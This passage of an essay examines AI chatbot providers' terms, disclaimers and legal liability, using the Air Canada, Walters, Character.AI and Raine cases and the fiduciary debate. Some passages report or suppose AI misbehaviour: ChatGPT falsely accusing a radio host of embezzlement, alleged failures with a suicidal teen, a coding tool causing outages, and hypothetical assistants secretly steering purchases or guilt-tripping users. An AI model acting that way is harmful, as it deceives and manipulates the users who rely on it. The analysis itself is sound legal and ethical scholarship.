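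Pandit and colleagues argue that several of these terms may be unfair under EU law. The Unfair Contract Terms Directive covers terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Its list of potentially unfair terms includes those that limit consumers' rights when a service performs inadequately. Users accept responsibility for outputs but can't inspect the model, see its hidden instructions or control how it was trained, which is a fairly clear imbalance. Pandit and colleagues are more cautious about the legal result, noting that warranty disclaimers are probably common in other industries and that they didn't study advertising or other documents outside the terms. Most of the providers also qualified their disclaimers with a phrase such as "to the extent permitted by law". That may help a clause hold up in court, but ordinary users still have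 to work out what the law permits.

*Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026) examines whether users can find out who is answerable. Aaronson and Moreno compared the websites and technical documents of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and put the same five questions to older and newer models from each company. None of the four websites identified anyone, at any level of the company, as accountable for responsible AI. GPT-5 answered that responsibility lies with the people and organisations that design, deploy and regulate AI systems, which puts more of it on OpenAI than OpenAI's own terms do. Chatbots are unreliable sources about their makers, as Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge, so the websites' failure to identify anyone accountable is better evidence than the chatbots' answers.

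Providers also disclaim uses that they encourage. From October 29, 2025, OpenAI's policies barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's appropriate involvement. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025), ChatGPT would still draft a contract if asked. The head of OpenAI's health team said ChatGPT would remain "a great resource" for understanding legal and health information. One lawyer told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI wanted to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Another doubted that the wording would be a sufficient defence, but thought that if a user accused OpenAI of malpractice, the company might countersue the user for breaking the terms.

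The best-known mismatch between a company's terms and its description of its product is Microsoft's. In the Copilot terms that took effect on October 24, 2025, Microsoft (2025) told users that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only", that they shouldn't rely on it for important advice, and that they used it at their own risk. Yet in a note for individual users, Microsoft describes Copilot as helping people "move from idea to finished work", including spreadsheets and e-mails.

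The contrast is slightly unfair, because the terms don't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot unless a particular app says they do. Microsoft also promised to change the wording in April 2026. In ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, a spokesperson says the wording is left over from Copilot's launch as a search companion in Bing. Microsoft's older *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* did contain similar wording, and told people not to use the service for "advice of any kind". But Microsoft had "rewritten and reorganized" its terms in October 2025 and kept the sentence. Whatever the reason, users who have read both the advertising and the terms can't tell which describes the product, so the disclaimer does little to help them protect themselves.

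### Four cases

Courts have mostly avoided deciding whether a provider can use a warning to defend itself against an injured user's claim. Of the four best-known cases, one was about an airline's chatbot, one was about a man who hadn't used the assistant, and two were about teenagers who died.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page explaining that the airline didn't give the discount after travel. He bought tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused his claim.

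In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt and that he could have found the right answer on the linked page. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to think one part of it more accurate than another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't settle whether a prominent disclaimer beside the chatbot would have changed the outcome. Even with a disclaimer, though, a chatbot is of little use to customers who must check its answers against the airline's own website.

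Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025). Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money. Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI had warned him about errors, ChatGPT had told him it couldn't open the link he gave it, and he soon established that the accusation was false. The court also found no proof of negligence, partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and warn users about them. It found that Walters hadn't shown any damages either.

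This ruling doesn't easily extend to users' own injuries, though providers will want to apply it there. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so a warning may prevent the harm by keeping the reader from believing it. Riehl didn't believe the accusation, but the man on warfarin believed what he read about ibuprofen despite the warning, so it didn't protect him. The ruling also didn't rest on Walters having accepted a risk, since he wasn't using ChatGPT and nobody had warned him.

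*Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot based on a television character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. A notice above each chat reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned design defects, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in the conversations, which distinguishes the case from the one about the mushroom encyclopedia. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and didn't publish the terms, so no jury considered the notice and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

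*Raine v. OpenAI* may answer the question more fully. Adam Raine was sixteen when he died by suicide in April 2025, after confiding in ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. His parents sued in August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their claim that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If this is true, it is the kind of evidence needed under the design rule, because OpenAI already had the safeguard.

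OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its answer, covered in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. But Aaronson and Moreno write that the chatbot did not encourage him to get professional help. The transcripts should show which account is right. OpenAI (2025) gave them to the court under seal and reported in December that the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed.

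The company also cited its terms, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, banned them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safety measures, and had users agree not to rely on its output as their only source of truth. It attributed any harm at least partly to Adam's misuse of the product.

This is a weak use of the terms. In most of the United States, minors can cancel their contracts, for the same reason that they usually can't consent to surgery. A rule against discussing suicide also protects nobody if the people most likely to break it are suicidal. Whether ChatGPT caused the death is a separate question, and OpenAI could win on that without relying on its terms.

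No court had ruled on these arguments by late July 2026. On January 30, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a petition to coordinate *Raine* with similar suits. *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (MLex, 2026) reports that a judge granted the petition for twelve cases and paused them until they had a trial judge. There were about two dozen suits by July, lawyers expected at least 50, and the litigation could last for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026).

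### The case for leaving losses with users

There are good arguments for leaving some losses with users. Users control much that the provider can't see, including what they tell the assistant, whether they follow its answer, and whether they stop when they notice blood. If the man on warfarin never told the assistant about his prescription, and ignored a question about other medicines, the provider could have done little more. Making providers pay for every bad outcome would also give users less reason to be careful.

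Liability costs money too. Suppose one answer in 100,000 causes a loss for which a court would award £2,000. Full liability would then cost the provider 2p per answer before lawyers' fees, or £4 for someone who asks 200 questions a month. A company could add that to the price of a paid subscription. On the free plan, it might instead refuse all medical and legal questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

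But if the provider isn't liable, one unlucky user bears the whole £2,000 loss, which a small charge to everyone would have covered. Liability also gives a provider a reason to fix the mistakes that are cheapest to prevent. The argument from price therefore supports limits on liability for small financial losses much better than it supports a $100 cap on compensation for a bleeding stomach.

I think the argument from autonomy is the best of the three. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, a person who authorises something takes on some of the responsibility for what follows. A user who wants the freedom to rely on an assistant without constant warnings or a company's permission can't reasonably ask the company to take responsibility for the outcome of every choice he makes. Most people would think it insulting to stop adults from climbing mountains or starting restaurants. If informed consent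 never changed who was responsible, it would be hard to see why a provider should obtain it.

But this argument covers only the risks that a user knowingly took.

### The person nearest the accident

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the people nearest to an automated system take the blame for its failures. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The operators received much of the blame, although a light on their control panel had led them to think a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

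Elish wrote about trained operators who supervised machines, so the comparison with users is imperfect. An operator's job is to supervise the machine, and doing it badly may injure other people. The man on warfarin had no such duty and was himself the one who got hurt, which makes it worse to treat him as a safety device. A duty to check every answer gives him formal control over the result without the knowledge he would need to exercise it.

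The same thing can happen to professionals. TechSpot mentions at least two outages at Amazon's cloud division in which engineers had let an AI coding tool make changes without enough oversight. Amazon attributed the outages to user error, and it may have been right, since engineers can refuse to give a tool that much access. "User error" is a fair description when the user had the skill, time and authority to prevent the mistake, but less so when the company designed the process so that nobody would check the tool's work.

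### Duties that users can't sign away

If consent isn't enough to shift responsibility to users, the law could give providers duties that don't depend on it. In "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that some digital companies that collect personal data should owe their users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, as fiduciaries such as doctors and lawyers do. A fiduciary has to act in good faith towards people who depend on them and can't easily monitor them. A company couldn't escape these duties through a clause in its terms, just as a lawyer can't have clients sign away the duty not to betray them.

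The duties Balkin proposes would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from users' data and show them advertisements, but it couldn't invite their trust and then use it against them. For an assistant, this might rule out secretly steering a customer to a flight at twice the price, or keeping a lonely man in conversation by making him feel guilty. The provider wouldn't be liable for every honest mistake.

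Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the proposal in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019). They pointed out that directors of American companies already owe duties to shareholders. If a company earns more by keeping people online and collecting their data, its directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Doctors have conflicts of interest too, but their income doesn't normally depend on keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen also feared that vague duties would make companies such as Facebook look trustworthy and weaken the case for stronger measures, including limits on their business models and market power.

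Balkin answered that duties to shareholders don't entitle a company to break the law. If the law required loyalty to users, directors would have to seek profits within that limit, as they do with pollution rules. This deals with the formal conflict, but companies would still have an incentive to test the limit.

The fiduciary comparison fits an AI assistant better than it fits Facebook, because an assistant advises each user on their own affairs, including questions people don't usually ask a social network, such as whether to stop taking a medicine. Khan and Pozen's objection still applies to a provider whose revenue depends on advertising or on time spent chatting. A duty of loyalty would be easier to enforce if it came with specific prohibitions, such as a ban on hidden sponsorship, because courts wouldn't have to work out from scratch what loyalty to a billion people requires.

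### When it is fair to shift responsibility

A provider can fairly leave a loss with a user if the user knew about the kind of mistake that caused it and how serious such a mistake could be. The user must also have been able to check the answer, or do without it, with effort and expense that were reasonable given the stakes. The provider must first have taken proper care, including making any inexpensive design change that would have prevented the harm, and must not have advertised the use it disclaims. The loss must be the user's own, and the user must have had the capacity to decide and been free from illegitimate pressure.

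The tenant who gave one month's notice could meet these conditions. Suppose the assistant tells her that it hasn't seen her lease, that many leases require two months, and that she should read the notice clause before she writes to her landlord. She has the lease in a drawer but doesn't check it. It would then be fair for her to bear the £1,000 loss, even though the assistant's guess was wrong.

The man on warfarin doesn't meet these conditions if he saw only the usual disclaimer and a simple question about his other medicines would have prevented the mistake. If the assistant asked and he said he took nothing else, most of the responsibility moves to him. But he might have forgotten the warfarin or not thought it relevant, so a court could still hold the provider partly responsible if the provider knew that users often leave out medicines and did nothing about it.

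The case of the woman with chest pain is harder. If the assistant clearly tells her that it can't rule out a heart attack and that emergency services can check tonight, she has a real chance to protect herself. If she understands this and stays at home because she hates hospitals, she has made her own decision. But if the assistant adds that the pain is probably indigestion, the provider has weakened its own warning and should share responsibility for the result.

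If carbon monoxide poisons a tenant, a warning that the AI assistant's provider gave the landlord cannot shift the tenant's loss. A court might divide the damages between the landlord and the provider, depending on what each could have done to prevent the poisoning.
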